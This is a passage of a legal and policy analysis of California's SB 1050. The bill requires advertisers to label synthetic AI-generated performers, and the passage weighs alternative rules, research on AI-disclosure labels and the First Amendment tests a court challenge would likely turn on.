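Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach to artificial intelligence advertising* (2026), a comment that the libertarian think tank sent to state senators in May, had already proposed a similar limit, based on how advertising law treats human actors. California doesn't require every commercial to disclose that it uses actors. Notices such as "actor portrayal" are for ads that seem to show real customers describing their own experience. The foundation suggested treating synthetic performers the same way, requiring a label only when the ad looks like a genuine testimonial or professional endorsement.

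The table compares the three rules, assuming that each ad is a video or audio ad and meets the law's other conditions.

| Use of a synthetic performer | Enacted law | TechNet's deception test | "Real customer" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager in before-and-after acne pictures | Label | Label | Label |
| Doctor who recommends the cream | Label | Probably | Label |
| Woman who silently applies the cream | Label | Probably | Unclear |
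| Announcer who reads the price | Label | Probably not | No label |
| Crowd that cheers the slogan | Probably | Probably not | No label |

The "real customer" rule would be easier to defend than TechNet's because it doesn't require proof that each ad is deceptive. But it is weakest for a very common kind of cosmetics ad, in which a woman with perfect skin applies the product and says nothing. She isn't giving a testimonial, although viewers may draw the same conclusion from her face as from the teenager's.

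A testimonial-only law would also have overlapped with federal law. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from using testimonials that materially misrepresent that the person giving them exists. The California law would have added a fixed label and enforcement by state prosecutors, but not much new protection.

The comparison with actors makes it harder for the sponsor to explain why only synthetic performers should need a label. Viewers who assume that a synthetic performer has benefited from the product may assume the same about a hired actress, and they will often be wrong. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who presented the bill, acknowledged that the real people in ads are often actors.

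There is a reasonable case for labeling ads that demonstrate a product. When an actress rubs cream into her cheek, the camera records how the cream looks on real skin, unless someone retouches the footage. If the woman is generated, software determines how her skin looks.

The US Supreme Court drew a related distinction in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). A television commercial seemed to show Rapid Shave cream softening sandpaper so that a razor could shave it clean, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court held that presenting the mock-up as proof was deceptive, whether or not the cream could shave real sandpaper. It said advertisers could still use mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, if the potatoes were just part of the scene and didn't serve as proof of the ice cream's texture or color.

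The synthetic teenager is like the plexiglass because both are offered as proof. A generated crowd in the background is more like the potatoes, which aren't. The radio announcer isn't offered as proof either, so this argument doesn't explain why the law covers him.

### Whether the performer is the deception

Supporters made a broader argument that does cover the announcer. Friedlander told the Judiciary Committee that a commercial's message need not be misleading "if the messenger itself is a deception". On this view, an unlabeled synthetic performer misleads people by its nature, because it is meant to make them believe they are seeing or hearing a human.

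TechNet was concerned with false beliefs about the product, while Friedlander thought a false belief about the speaker was enough to justify a label. The two kinds of belief are connected because trust in a speaker can affect whether someone believes a sales pitch, but the connection is weak when an announcer only reads out a price.

Bauer-Kahan's reason was that she wanted to be able to tell whether she was watching a real human, regardless of whether it affected anyone's purchases. Ash Kalra, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, compared this to "knowing whether something's organic or not". He thought lawmakers would have to decide whether the public's wish to know was important enough to justify labeling ads that deceive no one.

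California law gives this view some support, because a fact can be material even if it has no effect on how the product works. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." without having to show that the locks were defective. The court noted that some buyers care where a product comes from or how it was made, for example whether food is kosher. A buyer who prefers companies that hire human actors could make a similar argument. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee expected some consumers to consider the use of human actors when deciding what to buy.

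*Kwikset*, though, concerned a false statement about a product, while SB 1050 concerns failing to disclose something about the ad. The organic comparison also has a problem, because nobody has to label ordinary food "not organic". Farmers who meet the standard may choose to advertise that they do, and the law stops others from falsely claiming it. The closest equivalent would be a voluntary "human performers only" label, which companies can already use. Shoppers would have to guess about ads without the label, as they already do with vegetables that aren't labeled organic.

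It is unclear how many people care. Senator Angelique Ashby told the committee that more than 75% of American adults want steps taken to regulate such content, but she didn't name the poll. People who support regulation may also still buy the advertised product after seeing a label.

### What AI labels do to trust and buying

Each side can cite experiments, but most test news posts or workplace tasks, and none of those below used the two phrases in SB 1050.

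Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, creative workers, investment funds and others who either did or didn't disclose using AI. People consistently put less trust in those who disclosed it than in those who said nothing, and trust was lower still when someone else exposed the AI use.

Supporters can cite the first result as evidence that the audience cares, and the second as a reason for advertisers to be open, while opponents can argue from the first that the label harms an honest company. Both are right, but the first result is somewhat worse for TechNet. The coalition's April letter described advertising law as focused on whether a representation is likely to influence consumers' decisions. If buyers turn away after learning that a performer is synthetic, that suggests the fact was material to them.

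A good reply is that people may react to a label for the wrong reason. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and less worth sharing, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false, and occurred largely because participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

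A similar mistake could hurt the skin-cream company, because a viewer might infer from the label that the cream is fake or untested even if the company's claims are accurate. The headline result supports the opponents, but headlines are a poor proxy for cosmetics commercials. People read a headline to learn whether something happened, whereas they already expect some artifice in an ad.

An industry study published by Yahoo and Publicis Media in 2024 points the other way. When consumers noticed an AI disclosure in an ad, the ad's appeal was 47% higher, its perceived trustworthiness 73% higher, and trust in the company 96% higher. These numbers suggest that a label would benefit advertisers, but they deserve caution because people who notice a small disclosure may be paying more attention to the ad or liking it more, and because both companies earn their money from advertising.

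Labels may also inform people without changing what they do. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage and colleagues randomly assigned 911 participants to see social media content with one of ten label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to believe that the content was AI-generated, but didn't significantly change their willingness to like, comment on or share it. This supports the law if its purpose is to tell people what is real, and suggests that labels may cost advertisers little. It is less encouraging for actors who hope that labels will make synthetic performers unprofitable.

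TechNet warned that consumers would learn to ignore labels that appear everywhere. In its June letter, TechNet said that courts had recognized this danger, but it cited no case or data.

The worry that people will tune out frequent labels is reasonable. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's responses to repeated computer warnings over five days, and included a three-week field experiment with phone app permission warnings. As people saw more warnings, they paid less attention to them and heeded them less often. Compliance fell more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. On this evidence, a standard AI notice in every commercial could soon become as easy to ignore as a cookie banner. SB 1050 lets advertisers vary the design, but few have reason to make the notice more noticeable than necessary.

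Fatigue is an argument for fewer labels, but labeling only some ads can mislead people about the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) reports two experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked those. If Californians get used to labels on synthetic performers, they may likewise assume that every unlabeled performer is human. TechNet's narrower test would have left more synthetic performers unlabeled and made that assumption wrong more often. The enacted law has the same problem because clones of famous people need no label.

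A better test of the law would show people real commercials over several weeks, with and without the law's two phrases, and measure what they believed and bought. Until someone runs such a test, a court will have to rely on less direct evidence.

### The two constitutional tests

The First Amendment protects advertising, but less strongly than political or artistic speech. It also limits the government's power to make advertisers say things. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff discussed two Supreme Court tests, and the choice between them could decide a case about SB 1050.

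*Central Hudson* (1980) is the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech. A court asks up to four questions:

1. Is the ad truthful and about something lawful? If not, the state can ban it.
2. Does the state have a substantial interest in the restriction?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is it no more extensive than necessary? (Later cases require a reasonable fit, not the mildest rule imaginable.)

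Patack used this test when she told legislators that the bill limits commercial speech and isn't confined to misleading ads.

*Zauderer* (1985) sets an easier test for required disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding factual information. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state doesn't have to show that no narrower rule would work.

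SB 1050 fits *Zauderer* better than *Central Hudson* because it doesn't forbid any commercial. The company can run the same video with the same woman as long as it adds a few words. A court that applied *Zauderer* would probably uphold the law in most cases.

### How the Ninth Circuit applies them

Any appeal from a federal challenge in California would go to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), that court allowed the city to require cellphone shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency exposure, holding that a required disclosure can serve a substantial interest other than preventing deception. California could therefore defend the label as useful information even for ads that mislead no one.

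The court was stricter in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). California's Proposition 65 requires warnings for chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. The state had listed glyphosate, a weedkiller, after an international agency classified it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed.

The Ninth Circuit held that the warning didn't qualify for *Zauderer* review. It wasn't purely factual and uncontroversial, because it made businesses convey one side of an ongoing scientific dispute. A version that mentioned the dispute didn't qualify either. The court then applied the tougher *Central Hudson* test, and the warning failed, partly because the state could spread its view in other ways, such as its own advertising campaign.

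The SB 1050 label should do much better at the first stage. Whether the skin-cream woman is synthetic is a fact about how the company made its ad. The company knows the answer, and scientists don't disagree about it. The state also couldn't replace the label with its own advertising campaign, because it doesn't know which performers are synthetic.

The controversy over replacing actors with AI seems a weak reason for a challenger to call the label controversial, because the company only has to state that a performer is synthetic, not that this is bad. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. But that notice required clinics that opposed abortion to tell women how to get one elsewhere, whereas SB 1050 only requires advertisers to disclose a fact about their own ads.

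*Wheat Growers* is more of a problem for unusual ads, because the court also held that a literally true statement can be misleading and therefore not "purely factual". If AI has replaced only an actress's face, "no human performer is depicted" would mislead viewers about her work. The advertiser can use the other phrase or something similar, which makes the law easier to defend.

### How the findings fit the cases

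The legislature's findings, in GovBuddy's copy of the act, follow the language of these cases closely:

- Consumers have a "substantial interest" in knowing when an ad uses a synthetic performer that they could reasonably take for a human. *Central Hudson* and *CTIA* require a substantial interest.
- The disclosure is "necessary to prevent deceptive or misleading advertising practices". *Zauderer* was about preventing deception.
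- The legislature intends a "purely factual commercial disclosure". This repeats part of *Zauderer*'s test.

All three points were in the February draft, so the drafters expected a constitutional challenge from the beginning. Subdivision (d)(2) adds that the section doesn't regulate an ad's expressive or informational content beyond the required disclosure.

A court will consider these findings but won't accept them as proof. The first describes the consumers' interest, whereas the constitutional test concerns the state's. That mismatch is probably harmless, since states regularly act to protect consumers. The more serious weakness is that the findings cite no evidence.

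### Where the law's breadth could hurt it

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur voted for the bill in June but worried that it would be at risk if legislators hadn't "shown sufficient harm". He asked Ashby to consider making actual consumer harm part of the standard. She promised to look at the issue, but the final text has no such requirement.

Zbur had reason to worry, because in *NIFLA* the Supreme Court also struck down a notice for unlicensed clinics on the ground that California had shown only a hypothetical harm. The harm in the acne cream ad is easy to explain, but to justify a label for the announcer who reads the price, California might have to rely mainly on the public's wish to know.

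Courts disagree about whether consumers' wish to know is enough to justify a required label. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, holding that consumer curiosity alone wasn't a strong enough interest. The decision doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, but Kalra's organic comparison is close to the justification the court rejected.

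A challenger could also argue that legislators wanted to discourage competition with human actors, not to inform shoppers. Ashby told the committee that synthetic performers let companies "avoid the responsibility of hiring real people", and Kalra called protecting entertainment jobs important. The findings wisely don't mention jobs, and courts usually give more weight to a statute's text than to what legislators said about it. A law can also have two purposes.

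The label is a small burden, because either phrase takes only a second or two to say. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that had to fill at least 20% of an ad for sugary drinks, because the city hadn't shown that a smaller one would fail. SB 1050 sets no minimum size or duration. The bill's opponents got the draft's stricter rules removed, which made the law easier to comply with but also harder to challenge as unduly burdensome.

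If a court applied *Central Hudson* instead, the exceptions could also make the law harder to defend. The law doesn't require a label for a star's cloned voice or a lifelike figure made with conventional graphics, even though either can mislead the audience about a performance. An advertiser could argue that a law with these gaps doesn't directly advance the interest in preventing deception, and then point to the "real customer" rule as a narrower alternative. California could answer that a legislature may address a problem one part at a time, and that likeness law already covers some of the rest.

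A court seems unlikely to strike down the whole law. A challenger has a better chance of winning an exemption for a particular kind of ad, such as one in which a generated crowd briefly cheers a slogan. Subdivision (g) makes the section's provisions and applications severable, so a court could exempt that ad and still require a label for the synthetic teenager.

### Lawsuits and federal preemption

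Kalra predicted that the law would "be challenged in court at some point", and Ashby agreed that legislators had to make it as "bulletproof" as they could. No one seems to have sued over SB 1050 by early December 2026. Someone could still sue before the law takes effect in January, because courts sometimes let businesses challenge a speech rule before anyone enforces it against them.

Two other California disclosure laws were already in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged AB 2013, the training-data law from which SB 1050 takes its definition of generative AI. A district court refused to block the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, arguing that the law advances an important interest in transparency. xAI has a stronger objection than an advertiser that must disclose a synthetic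 performer, because AB 2013 covers information that a company may regard as a trade secret.

The other case is a challenge to AB 56, which will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. The technology trade group NetChoice brought it in October 2026, arguing that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) describes the suit as accusing California of using public health concerns as a back door to regulating speech. NetChoice can compare the warnings to the one in *Wheat Growers*, because the effect of social media on mental health is disputed. A win for NetChoice on that ground wouldn't necessarily endanger SB 1050.

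The federal government could also try to override the law. On 11 December 2025, the day New York's governor signed that state's synthetic performer law, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

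An advertiser that uses a video generator could be called a deployer, so the order's language might reach SB 1050. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute. Congress would have to override SB 1050, or a court would have to find that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In court, the Justice Department would face the same question as a private challenger, which is whether the First Amendment allows a state to require a short factual label in an ad.
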